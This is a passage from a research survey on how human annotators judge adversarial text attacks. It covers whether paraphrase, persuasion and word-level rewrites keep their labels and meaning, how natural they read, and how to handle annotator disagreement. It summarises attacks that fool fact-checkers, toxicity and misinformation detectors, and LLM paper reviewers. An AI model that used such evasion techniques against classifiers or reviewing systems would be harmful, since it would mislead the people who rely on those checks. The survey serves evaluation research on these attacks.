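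Ribeiro and colleagues also turned frequent edits into general replacement rules and asked experts which ones preserved meaning. On average, the experts accepted 17.3 of 20 rules for sentiment but only 8.7 of 20 for questions about pictures. At least 20 participants accepted a sentiment rule that changes "is" to "was", though some definitions of paraphrase would exclude that change. These rules replace words, so they are closer to a word-level attack than to the paraphrases in the first experiment.

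The widest gap between label and meaning appears in Lei, Cao and colleagues' *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022). Their attack, PLAT, finds the phrases that most affect the victim model's prediction, blanks them out one at a time and uses a language model to fill each blank. An automatic filter then rejects fillings that are more typical of another label. They compared PLAT with CLARE, a word-level attack, and MAYA, which combines word replacement with paraphrasing parts of a sentence. All three succeeded on at least 97% of the Yelp reviews.

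Sixty volunteers without special training judged 100 successful attacks from each method, with six answers per example. They saw the original and the rewrite, with the changes in bold. They judged that no change had reversed the sentiment in 77.1% of answers for PLAT, 49.8% for CLARE and 53.5% for MAYA. They judged that the changes preserved the meaning in less than 40% of answers for every method, including 39.8% for PLAT and 33.3% for CLARE.

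The published examples show how this happens. One complaint said the quality of a restaurant's food had "really plummeted". CLARE changed the verb to "soared", which reverses the complaint, while PLAT wrote "also somewhat plummeted", which only weakens it. PLAT also replaced "Excellent food" with "I had nothing but fun", and "I love this place" with "I can't recommend Aptopia enough". Both rewrites are still positive, but the first no longer praises the food and the second invents a name.

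### Comparing the studies

| Study | Attack | What annotators decided | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iyyer and colleagues | SCPN; back-translation (no victim model) | Whether the text is a paraphrase | 100 pairs, 3 workers each | Not a paraphrase: 18.3%; 17.7% |
| Iyyer and colleagues | SCPN; back-translation | Sentiment of the rewrite | 100 successes per generator, 3 workers each | Gold label: 77.1%; 68.1% |
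| Iyyer and colleagues | SCPN; back-translation | Entailment label of the pair | 100 successes per generator, 3 workers each | Gold label: 77.7%; 81.0% |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Translation through other languages, program's first choice | Closeness of meaning, from 1 to 5 | 100 originals per task, at least 10 raters per rewrite | Fooled the model and kept the meaning: 26% (sentiment); 36% (pictures) |
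| Wang and colleagues | T3, which adds a sentence | Sentiment of the review | 100 reviews, majority vote | Correct: 82%, against 95% for originals |
| Qi and colleagues | StyleAdv; SCPN; GAN | Whether the sentiment is the same | 200 successes per method, 3 annotators each | Same: 49.5%; 43%; 3% |
| Lei and colleagues | PLAT; CLARE; MAYA | Whether any change reverses the sentiment | 100 successes per method, 6 answers each | Not reversed: 77.1%; 49.8%; 53.5% |
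| Lei and colleagues | PLAT; CLARE | Whether the meaning is the same | 100 successes per method, 6 answers each | Same: 39.8%; 33.3% |

Two studies tested SCPN on sentences from the same film-review collection. Its rate was 77.1% in Iyyer and colleagues' study and 43% in Qi and colleagues'. Much of the gap could come from how each study treated rewrites that no longer express a clear opinion. Iyyer and colleagues asked workers to choose a label such as positive or negative, so someone who couldn't tell would pick the original label about half the time. Qi and colleagues' annotators seem to have rejected unclear texts, since the GAN attack scored 3% and guessing would have given it a score near 50%.

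If the 57% of SCPN rewrites that failed Qi and colleagues' check had no recognisable sentiment, workers forced to guess would give half of them the original label. That would raise the pass rate from 43% to 71.5%, close to Iyyer and colleagues' figure. This is a rough upper estimate, because some of those rewrites had presumably reversed the sentiment instead.

Lei and colleagues treated unclear cases even more generously, because they asked only whether the sentiment had reversed. If "I love this place" becomes "I know this place", the praise is gone but nothing negative has replaced it. How unclear cases are counted matters a great deal for the early generator by Xu and colleagues, because annotators could not tell the sentiment of 80% of its rewrites. Its label-preservation rate would be 12% if unclear texts counted as failures, about 52% if annotators had to guess, and 92% if only reversals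 counted as failures.

In another respect Lei and colleagues' question is stricter than the others, because it concerns only the altered words, not the whole review. CLARE changed "I love this place" to "I hate this place" at the start of a review that went on to praise the burgers, the vegetables and the owner. A worker labelling the whole text might still call it positive, but the altered part is clearly negative. The 77.1% figures for PLAT and SCPN therefore measure different properties.

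The studies also differ in which rewrites the annotators saw. Iyyer and colleagues attacked a small neural network with ten filtered rewrites per original, while Qi and colleagues allowed up to 50 queries against stronger models. Roth and colleagues note that label-preservation rates vary widely between papers because there are no standard settings for instructions, strictness, crowd-work platforms or datasets. They consider it most important to apply the same evaluation to every attack being compared.

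Comparisons within a single study meet that condition, but small samples limit what they can show. Lei and colleagues found a 27-point lead for PLAT over CLARE, which is too large to be explained by which 100 reviews they sampled. Qi and colleagues' 6.5-point lead for StyleAdv over SCPN could easily be due to chance, even with 200 examples per method.

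## Do language models or people write more valid adversarial rewrites?

In two studies that compared people's adversarial rewrites with machines', the people's did worse on the validity check, even though a person who understands a sentence should be able to reword it without changing its meaning. One study used word-level algorithms and the other used a language model. Language models write far more fluently than the paraphrase generators of 2018 to 2022, which often lost clauses or chose the wrong sense of a word. The language model's rewrites did better than people's on a test of whether they kept the gist of a story, but they lost more of the details.

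### Persuasive rewrites of factual claims

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that label claims as true or false. The claims came from FEVER and FEVEROUS, two collections that pair each claim with evidence from Wikipedia. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, rewrote each claim using 23 persuasion techniques, including slogans, appeals to fear and deliberate vagueness. The prompt required the factual content to stay identical.

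Persuasion works by changing emphasis and framing, so Leite and colleagues required each rewrite to keep the original claim's label but not necessarily its full meaning. They checked 690 rewrites, 30 for each technique. A trained annotator saw the rewrite and the Wikipedia evidence but not the original claim, because its wording might have influenced the verdict. The annotator identified the rewrite's central factual assertion and labelled it "true", "false" or "not enough information". A rewrite passed if this verdict matched the gold label.

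Leite and colleagues then excluded every technique that preserved the label in 80% of cases or fewer. The published percentages for each technique give these counts:

| Techniques | Rewrites checked | Kept the label | Reversed the label | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 retained | 450 | 406 (90.22%) | 7 (1.56%) | 37 (8.22%) |
| 8 excluded | 240 | 99 (41.3%) | 8 (3.3%) | 133 (55.4%) |
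| All 23 | 690 | 505 (73.2%) | 15 (2.2%) | 170 (24.6%) |

Reversals are rare among the retained techniques. The paper's text gives a rate of less than 1.5%, while its table gives 1.56%. Of the 185 rewrites that failed, 170 had become impossible to verify.

A rewrite reverses a label only if the evidence supported the original claim but contradicts the new one, or vice versa. A model told to keep the facts seldom produces such a rewrite. It can much more easily turn a factual claim into an opinion, a warning or a vague remark. For example, the claim that a company opened a plant in 1998 might become a warning that such plants will ruin the town, which evidence about the opening date neither supports nor refutes. Appeals to fear had this problem in 28 of 30 cases.

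Some techniques also conflicted with the instruction to preserve the facts. The strawman definition required the model to misrepresent the claim, and only 5 of the 30 strawman rewrites kept their label. Better writing would not solve this, because following the definition means changing the claim.

The victim models could answer only "true" or "false", so neither answer was correct for an unverifiable rewrite. The attack still counted as a success if the prediction changed.

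### What excluding whole techniques does to the success rate

The published success rates cover only the 15 retained techniques. Excluding the other eight could have raised or lowered the rate for an attacker who picks a technique at random, depending on how often those eight changed predictions. It can only have lowered the rate or left it unchanged for an attacker who tries every technique and keeps the most damaging result, because that attacker has fewer versions to choose from.

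Excluding whole techniques is also imprecise. In the checked sample, it discarded 99 rewrites that had kept their label and retained 44 that had not. A single rewrite could determine whether a technique was excluded. Appeals to urgency kept the label in 24 of 30 cases and were excluded, while name-calling kept it in 25 and was retained. The 90.22% average is probably slightly too high because it comes from the same sample used to select the techniques.

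About 10% of the retained rewrites were therefore invalid, which matters more when the attack's success rate is low. One victim model, built on the language model RoBERTa, received the FEVER evidence along with each claim. With a random technique, the attack made it accept 7.0% of the false claims it had previously rejected and reject 39.2% of the true claims it had previously accepted. If invalid rewrites were equally common among true and false claims, they could account for all of the successes on false claims but only about a quarter of those on true claims.

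When the attacker could choose the most damaging of the 15 versions, the 7.0% rose to 75.9%. On average, about 1.5 of every 15 versions would be invalid, and the attacker might pick one of those. The annotator checked a random sample, so the 90.22% doesn't describe the versions the attacker selected.

Deliberate vagueness shows why the selection matters. It was the most effective technique when the victim model had evidence, and the model accepted 38% of false FEVER claims rewritten this way. The original label still held in 28 of the 30 cases checked. In one example, "50 days" became "approximately one and a half months", which would turn a false claim into a true one if the real figure were 45 days.

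Leite and colleagues repeated the random attack on FEVEROUS with rewrites by another small model, Llama 3 8B, and accuracy fell by almost the same amount. But the manual check covered only Qwen's rewrites, so it did not measure how many of Llama's were valid.

### People against a language model

In the deception experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, people and Llama 3.3 received the same instructions for rewriting the personal stories, including to keep the core facts and events recognisable. Raters can't tell from a text whether its story really happened, so the researchers checked whether the rewrites preserved the meaning rather than the label.

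A separate group of 349 people rated how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the story, giving 3,490 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The unaltered stories averaged 3.56, the model's rewrites 3.66 and the human rewrites 3.15. The difference between the model's rewrites and the originals could be due to chance, but the human rewrites scored clearly lower.

Even the originals scored well below 5, the top of the scale. One likely reason is that the researchers had cut the stories to about 500 characters, so a summary could mention events no longer in the text. The originals' average is therefore a better standard for the rewrites than 5.

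To make the groups comparable, Pfründer and colleagues removed the lowest-rated human rewrites one by one until the statistical evidence for a difference from the originals fell below a set level. They removed 70 of the 293 rewrites, or 23.9%. That number depends on the group's average and the stopping rule, so it doesn't mean that 70 rewrites failed a fixed standard of validity. Ratings of the model's rewrites were about as spread out as ratings of the human ones, and some of the model's rewrites probably scored as low as the human rewrites that were removed, but the researchers kept them all.

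Pfründer and colleagues also excluded 52 of the model's 330 attacks because at least one version was more than 20 words shorter than the original. The website that the human attackers used blocked such versions automatically. Shortening a story can easily lose content, so this exclusion may have removed some of the model's worst rewrites before anyone rated them.

After all exclusions, the success rates were:

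| Goal of the rewrite | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Across both goals, people succeeded in 117 of 223 attacks, or 52.5%. If the 70 removed rewrites were counted as failed attacks, the rate would be 117 of 293, or 39.9%.

A three-sentence summary can't show whether a rewrite kept the details. In one published example, the writer picks up a niece at about 9 a.m., takes her to breakfast and decides to forget about dieting for the day. The human rewrite kept these details but described a typical day instead of a particular one. The model's rewrite kept the breakfast but dropped the time and the diet, and added a line about creating "lasting memories". A short summary would probably mention only the breakfast, which both rewrites kept.

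The analysis of all 501 remaining rewrites gave a similar result. The number of distinct references to times, such as days and dates, fell by an average of 0.65 per story in the model's rewrites and 0.27 in the human ones. References to quantities fell by 0.21 in the model's rewrites and hardly changed in the human ones. This comparison leaves out the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, which may have lost more. Still, it suggests that the model's rewrites were rated higher because they kept the gist of the stories, since they lost more of the details.

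### Do human attackers lose sight of the constraint?

People did worse in an earlier word-level experiment too. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), 43 crowd workers tried to change film reviews so that a sentiment classifier would get them wrong. They could only replace individual words and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. They saw the classifier's response after each change.

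Four algorithms attacked the same 170 reviews. Genetic repeatedly combines and alters candidate texts, BAE takes replacement words from a language model, and SememePSO searches for words that share basic units of meaning. The fourth, TextFooler, is the synonym-based attack that Xu and colleagues also tested. Other crowd workers then rated the sentiment of each result from 1 to 5, and Mozes and colleagues compared the average rating with the gold label.

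| Attacker | Success rate | Successful rewrites that kept the sentiment | Unsuccessful rewrites that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 90% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 98% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 100% (one review) |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | None failed |

Pfründer and colleagues say this study found that human changes stayed valid more often than automated ones, but the sentiment ratings show the opposite.

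The percentages leave out texts with an average rating of exactly 3, so rewrites with no clear sentiment didn't count as failures. This is one reason TextFooler's 93% is so much higher than the 69% that Xu and colleagues found on short Yelp reviews, where "cannot tell" answers did count against it. Without those answers, the 69% would be about 77%. A bad replacement can also matter less in a longer review. TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", but raters who read the whole review still gave it the most negative score.

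One explanation for the human result is that the attackers concentrated on fooling the classifier and forgot to preserve the sentiment. They got constant feedback on the prediction but none on whether the review's meaning had changed. The website also highlighted the words that most affected the prediction. In a film review, these are often the words that express the opinion, so the highlighting drew attention to the words whose replacement was most likely to change the sentiment.

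The attackers did try to keep the sentiment, as the task required, but they didn't always succeed. In a practice task without this requirement, they changed the prediction in 86% of cases, compared with 49% in the main task.

The algorithms also had tools that the people lacked. TextFooler, for example, uses an automatic filter to keep the rewrite close to the original. Algorithms can also test far more versions. People averaged 10.9 classifier queries per successful attack that kept the sentiment, compared with 293 for BAE and about 141,000 for SememePSO. A person with only a few attempts has more reason to make a large change. The gap could therefore come from the tools and the number of attempts as much as from a loss of attention.

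The newer experiment removes some of these differences by giving Llama 3.3 the same instructions, feedback and limit of ten attempts as the people. The average rating of its rewrites stayed level with that of the originals, so feedback from a classifier doesn't make every attacker drift from the original text. Llama 3.3 also almost never succeeded in making a true story look invented, while people succeeded about half the time.

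The human attackers' accounts suggest that they succeeded partly by changing the content. One person trying to make a story look invented wrote that a neighbour had "dropped dead" instead of "passed away", to sound callous. Another removed specific details, including the food. Changing details was the main strategy in 30.8% of successful human attacks and 12.3% of unsuccessful ones. These figures exclude the 70 removed rewrites, so they don't show whether changing details caused the low ratings.

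A better test of drift would have some people rewrite the same texts without trying to fool a classifier, but neither study did this. Pfründer and colleagues made this comparison only for the language model. On its first attempt, the model made 53.8% of the invented stories look true when asked to fool the classifier, and 35.4% when asked only to paraphrase. Much of its success therefore came from its ordinary writing style, which may explain how it stayed close to the gist.

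### Other checks of rewrites by language models

Language models have an advantage over word replacement in attacks on misinformation detectors. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) had a language model rephrase passages. They split its rewrites into small changes and applied these until the victim model's prediction changed. Two linguists compared the results with successful word-level attacks on the same texts, without knowing which was which.

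When the linguists had a preference, they chose the language-model version as closer in meaning 64% of the time for propaganda, 66% for fact-checking, 69% for rumours and 75% for highly partisan news. One word-level attack had replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward", which broke the grammar and removed a fact. The linguists were only comparing two rewrites, so the one they preferred could still be invalid.

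Three newer studies estimate how often a language model keeps the meaning when it rewrites a text for a particular effect.

- Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had four researchers judge 282 rewritten scientific claims. They found 81.8% consistent with the original. The share was 90.0% when the model had only inserted a decorative word, and 74.5% when it had tried to impress reviewers.
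- In *Beyond Belief* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote deceptive messages to make them look more or less credible. Both annotators judged that 55 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the meaning and the request.
- In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), three experts decided whether pairs of texts described the same fact, and were right for 94%, 87% and 92.5% of pairs. Half of the 200 pairs were random combinations of texts, which are easy to tell apart. If the experts got all of those right, they accepted only 88, 74 and 85 of the 100 genuine rewrites.

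Most of these figures are between about 75% and 90%, higher than nearly all the label-preservation rates for the older paraphrase attacks. But the older studies mostly checked successful attacks, while these three sampled rewrites whether or not they had fooled a model. In the experiment by Mozes and colleagues, the rate for the same human attackers was 58% among successful attacks and 90% among rewrites sampled regardless of success.

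When a language model repeatedly revises a text to influence another model, the result can be fluent but lose the original meaning. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Kaneko tested one such method, PAIR, as a way to raise the scores that a language model gives to research papers. People rated the rewritten abstracts as moderately natural, but so poor at preserving meaning that Kaneko considered PAIR unsuitable for the task. *SPARTA* (2025) gives another example, from attacks on a system that finds objects in images. PAIR described a sauce so indirectly that the text could have meant sauce, oil or dressing, yet language models acting as judges accepted such rewrites. As with the persuasive claims, the rewrite was vague but did not contradict the original.

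Toxic language poses a special problem because language models tend to tone it down. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini only to paraphrase sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions. Ten native English speakers with linguistics backgrounds then classified the originals and paraphrases as formal, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing which were which. On this four-step scale, paraphrasing made derogatory sentences milder by an average of 0.87 steps and taboo sentences by 1.7.

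These were ordinary paraphrases, but the same tendency would inflate the success rate of an attack on a toxicity classifier. If the model replaces a slur with "individual", the classifier may be right to stop flagging the sentence. Przybyła and colleagues noticed similar euphemisms in their misinformation experiments, although their method discarded most of them.

An attack designed to keep the text harmful can avoid some of this. *Harder to Defend* (2026) describes a system that rewrites toxic Chinese text in more indirect language. Three annotators with a background in Chinese linguistics rated the harmfulness of the system's final output at an average of 3.97 out of 5. This suggests that much of the harm survived, but the average doesn't show how many rewrites were no longer toxic.

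## Do adversarial texts read naturally?

Readers notice word-level attacks more often than not, partly because a replacement word can sound wrong in its sentence. A fluent paraphrase has no single out-of-place word, but few studies have checked whether readers find paraphrase attacks natural. Results are also hard to compare because researchers use "natural" for several properties.

### Four properties called "natural"

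| Property | What a study asks its readers | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | Does the text follow the rules of grammar? | A correct sentence that nobody would write |
| Clear | How easy is the meaning to understand? | Clumsy but understandable wording |
| Apparently human-written | Did a person write this, or did a computer alter it? | A misspelling that looks like a person's typo |
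| Not visibly altered | Which words, or which of two versions, did a program change? | A text that was already awkward before the attack |

Attackers who want to deceive the reader have the most need for text that looks human-written, a property Morris and colleagues call non-suspicion. To test for it, judges see real and attacked texts in random order and guess which ones a computer has altered. A text passes if the share of judges who suspect it stays within a limit the researchers choose. If three of ten judges suspect a text, it passes with a limit of 30% but fails with a limit of 20%.

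Morris and colleagues asked ten judges per text whether film reviews had been altered by TextFooler. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tonni and colleagues reprint some of the votes, which vary widely between texts. Only one judge suspected a review in which "special" had become "singular", while seven suspected one in which "paper thin supporting characters" had become "paper lean favours qualities". Five suspected an unaltered review, perhaps because it contained the words "tearjerker" and "brogue".

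Other studies merge these properties or measure only one. In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025), three students gave each text a single score for grammar, fluency and coherence, so readers can't tell from a low score which of them was poor. In *SentAttack* (2026), a sentence-level attack on search systems, a GPT model rates fluency and is told to ignore the meaning and any sign of an attack. *TextCloak* (2026) had annotators rate separately whether a text looked suspicious, whether it was fluent and whether a person could still use it for its purpose. It alters texts to protect data from unauthorised training, not to fool a classifier, but the same three questions would suit an evaluation of an attack.

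### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy surveyed 16 earlier papers, most of which had fewer than ten annotators or none. For their own study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, they recruited 378 adults, about half of them through a crowd-work platform. The study used nine word-level attacks against sentiment classifiers for film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes) and business reviews (Yelp). No text was longer than 50 words.

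Each participant first saw ten texts one at a time: five successful attacks and five unrelated originals. For each text, participants chose the sentiment, answered a question about grammar, rated the clarity from 1 to 4, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who suspected a computer then marked the words that looked changed. Participants next saw four more attacked texts, along with the number of altered words. Finally, they saw those four beside their originals, judged whether the attack had added grammar errors, and rated from 1 to 4 how well it had preserved the meaning.

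Readers gave the gold label to 71.86% of the attacked texts, compared with 88.78% of the originals. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the attacked texts and 21.43% of the originals.

| Text | Given the gold label | Suspected of alteration | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA, a faster version of Genetic | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.7 |
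| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.7 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| All attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | 3.44 | – |

BAE and CLARE are among the three least suspected attacks, yet readers gave their texts the gold label only slightly more often than chance. Both take replacement words from a language model, which favours words that fit the surrounding text. In "the food was ___", "awful" fits as well as "delicious", so a replacement can reverse the sentiment. By contrast, readers often suspected Kuleshov's texts but nearly always recognised the sentiment. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between suspicion and correct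 labels is only 0.09. Nine attacks are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but a low suspicion rate did not guarantee that the label was unchanged.

The 60.33% suspicion rate may be too high for the texts that these attacks normally produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately sampled texts with different amounts of alteration, up to 40% of the words. By their published counts, the attack had changed more than a fifth of the words in about 63% of the texts shown to participants on their own. Suspicion rose with the number of changes. FGA and IGA never change more than a fifth of the words, which probably helps explain why FGA had the lowest suspicion rate. Participants also knew that a program might have replaced some words, so they were more alert than someone casually reading reviews.

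When participants suspected a text, they found 45.28% of its altered words, or 52.38% if they knew how many to look for. Picking words at random would have found between a fifth and a quarter, because the attacks had changed so many. Readers did about twice as well as chance but still missed about half of the changes.

### Clarity, grammar and suspicion

Participants were most suspicious of unclear texts. They suspected 86.8% of the attacked texts they scored lowest for clarity and 25.5% of those they scored highest. The second figure is close to the 21.43% for original reviews, so the clearest attacked texts looked almost as human as the originals.

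Dyrmishi and colleagues report that grammar errors, in contrast, did not predict suspicion, and that participants noticed errors more often in texts they took for human writing than in texts they suspected. The published figures give reason to doubt this. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "no" meant that it contained an error. Participants suspected 73.0% of the texts listed under "no" and 44.6% of those listed under "yes". If those headings refer to the question as participants read it, participants suspected texts more often when they noticed errors.

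Two other oddities suggest that the analysis reversed the answers. When readers saw texts alone, BERT-Attack had the lowest reported error rate (23.7%) and CLARE the highest (53.8%). When readers compared texts with their originals, BERT-Attack had the highest rate of added errors (55.4%) and CLARE the lowest (16.4%). The two measures should rise together, but their correlation across the nine attacks is −0.91. Participants also seemed to report fewer errors in more heavily altered texts, while a grammar-checking program found more. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute such mismatches to people and software judging grammar differently. Reversed answers would be a simpler explanation, so the study is weak evidence that readers overlook bad grammar.

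### Degrees of suspicion

Tonni and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate film reviews on a five-point scale, which shows how sure readers are, unlike a yes-or-no question. A 1 meant the worker was very confident that a human wrote the text without computer alteration, a 3 meant the worker was uncertain, and a 5 meant the worker was very confident that a computer had altered it. One-fifth of the 3,015 texts were originals, and the rest were attacked versions. Of the four attacks, Pruthi misspells words by changing characters, while Genetic, TextFooler and BAE replace words.

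| Text | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| Genetic | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Pruthi | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |
| All attacks | 2.42 | 27% | 71% |

Every average score is on the human side of 3. The differences between the originals and the texts from Genetic and TextFooler were just short of statistical significance.

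Workers thus seem much less suspicious here than in the questionnaire by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Tonni and colleagues point out that the results look more alike if any rating above 1 counts as suspicion, which gives 71% for attacked texts. But under that rule 61% of the originals also count as suspicious, nearly three times the 21.43% in the earlier study. Under either rule, the rate for attacked texts is only 10 percentage points higher than for originals, compared with 39 in the earlier study. The many heavily altered texts in the earlier study may explain part of this difference.

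The ranking of attacks changed too. BAE's texts looked more human than TextFooler's in the earlier study and less human in this one, and Tonni and colleagues don't know why. A claim that one attack reads more naturally than another may therefore hold only for the texts and instructions used to test it.

Tonni and colleagues tested one possible influence on the ratings, the workers' expectations. The main survey didn't tell workers that most of the texts were altered. In a smaller survey that did, the average rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but workers still rated the originals the most human and BAE's texts the least. Individual judgments varied widely in the main survey. Of the 315 texts that three workers rated, only 43 received the same score from all three.

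The ratings had almost no correlation with automatic measures of how closely a text resembled its original, so an attack can stay close to the original wording and still look suspicious. To reduce suspicion, Tonni and colleagues trained a program to predict the ratings and had TextFooler reject candidates with a predicted score above 2.5. Workers then compared 23 of TextFooler's more suspicious texts with the new versions and found the new version more human-looking in 18 pairs. The comparison didn't check whether the new versions kept the original label and meaning, so the improvement could have come at the expense of either.

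### What carries over to paraphrases

Neither study included paraphrase attacks. Tonni and colleagues left them out because few existed, the TextAttack library didn't offer them, and some, such as a film review in biblical style, would look out of place.

The suspicion rates for word-level attacks don't apply to paraphrases. A word-level attack leaves most of the sentence unchanged, so a substitution such as "paper lean" for "paper thin" stands out. A good paraphrasing model chooses all the words to fit together, which removes this clue. Older paraphrase generators often failed to do this, as the ungrammatical outputs of SCPN showed. Tonni and colleagues note that, in the evaluation by Lei and colleagues, phrase-level rewrites were less grammatical than human writing and about as grammatical as CLARE's outputs.

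Current language models write far better. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Dyrmishi's later summary of the 378-reader study, warns that the study predates the spread of these models and that their text may look far less suspicious. Word-level attacks haven't improved in the same way. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o judged only 28% to 38% of altered film reviews fluent, depending on which of five attacks was used.

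The result for BAE and CLARE does carry over, in that relatively unsuspicious texts often no longer fit their original label. Fluency makes this problem harder to notice. Suppose a review says that the service was slow but the food made up for it, and a rewrite says that the service was slow and the food was no better. A reader who sees only the rewrite would have no reason to suspect a change. It would pass a test of naturalness even though the opinion of the food has reversed.

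PAIR's rewrites scored fairly high for naturalness despite the poor meaning scores that made the attack unsuitable for Kaneko's purpose. Three doctoral students rated 64 rewritten research abstracts from 0 to 2 on both properties. PAIR, which has no check on meaning, averaged about 1.5 for naturalness but 0.6 for meaning. Kaneko's own attack, which discards candidates that fail automatic checks of similarity and fluency, averaged about 1.7 for both. Only the difference in meaning was too large to be due to chance, so naturalness ratings alone would not have clearly separated the two attacks.

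The same thing can happen when the target is a classifier. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news to evade other language models. They describe the rewrites as natural-looking, but when they read examples, they found that the hateful and toxic ones had become less aggressive and that spam had often lost its links and phone numbers, though a spammer could put those back.

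Readers can also detect paraphrases by their style. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked language models that score research papers, and asked students in the field to pick out the altered version of a paper shown beside the original. One attack, StyleAdv, rewrote sentences in biblical style. The students' reported accuracy was 73% for StyleAdv, 63% for TextFooler and 50% for BERT-Attack.

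These percentages leave out everyone who couldn't tell. They are consistent with 29 answers per attack, with 16 correct out of 22 for StyleAdv, 10 out of 16 for TextFooler and 4 out of 8 for BERT-Attack. These samples are too small to show that the paraphrase attack was easier to spot. The students also had the original for comparison, which an ordinary reader wouldn't have. When they saw only the altered paper and knew that it contained an attack, about 4 of the 19 who gave an answer for StyleAdv chose the right paragraph.

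Both experiments concern academic papers and language models that review them, so they provide little evidence of how a rewritten product review or spam message looks to readers. Pfründer and colleagues were better placed to find out, but their raters only compared each story with a summary, so the model's higher scores don't show whether readers would have thought a person wrote its stories.

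## What should be done when annotators disagree?

Annotators rarely agree on every text, so a validity figure depends partly on how researchers treat split votes. Suppose three of five annotators call a paraphrased film review positive and two call it negative. Some annotators may have been careless or poorly trained, the original review may already have been mixed, or the paraphrase may have made a clear review unclear. The attack is responsible for the disagreement only in the last case, but researchers can't tell which case applies from the vote on the paraphrase alone.

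Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe such causes in a formula. The label Y that annotator i gives to text j on occasion t is

**Y = μ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>**

Here μ is the true label, β the difficulty of the text, ρ the annotator's lasting tendencies and σ a passing lapse, for instance from tiredness. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all these influences in a set of entailment labels. Their formula has a single term for the text's difficulty, so researchers also need labels for the original to tell whether an attacked text was already difficult before the attack.

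### Telling the causes apart

Careless work is the easiest to detect, because researchers can mix in texts with an obvious answer. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, did this for ChaosNLI, which includes 100 new labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from the entailment datasets SNLI and MNLI. They first found pairs on which more than 95% of 50 people agreed. Workers had to label five of these correctly before they could start, and about 40% failed. About a tenth of the later questions were also clear cases, and workers whose accuracy on them fell below 75% were removed. The remaining workers' accuracy levelled off at around 92%, so even well-screened people got some clear cases wrong.

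Having annotators label the original text as well as the paraphrase lets us tell the other two causes apart. The table shows how many of five annotators chose the gold label for each version.

| Original | Rewrite | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | The attack made a clear text ambiguous |
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | The original was already ambiguous |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | The attack changed the true label |
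| 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | The gold label was wrong from the start |

Five votes are too few to settle the matter for a single text, but the pattern across a sample is informative.

### Fleiss' kappa

Many studies summarise agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement among annotators with the amount expected by chance. In this example, three annotators label four reviews:

| Review | Positive votes | Negative votes | Share of annotator pairs that agree |
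|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |

Three annotators form three pairs, and in a two-to-one vote only one pair agrees. The average agreement is therefore (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3) ÷ 4, or 0.67. Half of the twelve votes are positive, so two votes drawn at random would match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the largest possible agreement above chance:

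**κ = (0.67 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.33**

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the votes on B and D were reversed, to 3–0 and 2–1 for positive, the average agreement would still be 0.67. But ten of the twelve votes would be positive, which would raise chance agreement to 0.72 and lower kappa to −0.20. Two studies with equally consistent annotators can therefore report very different kappas if one has mostly positive texts.

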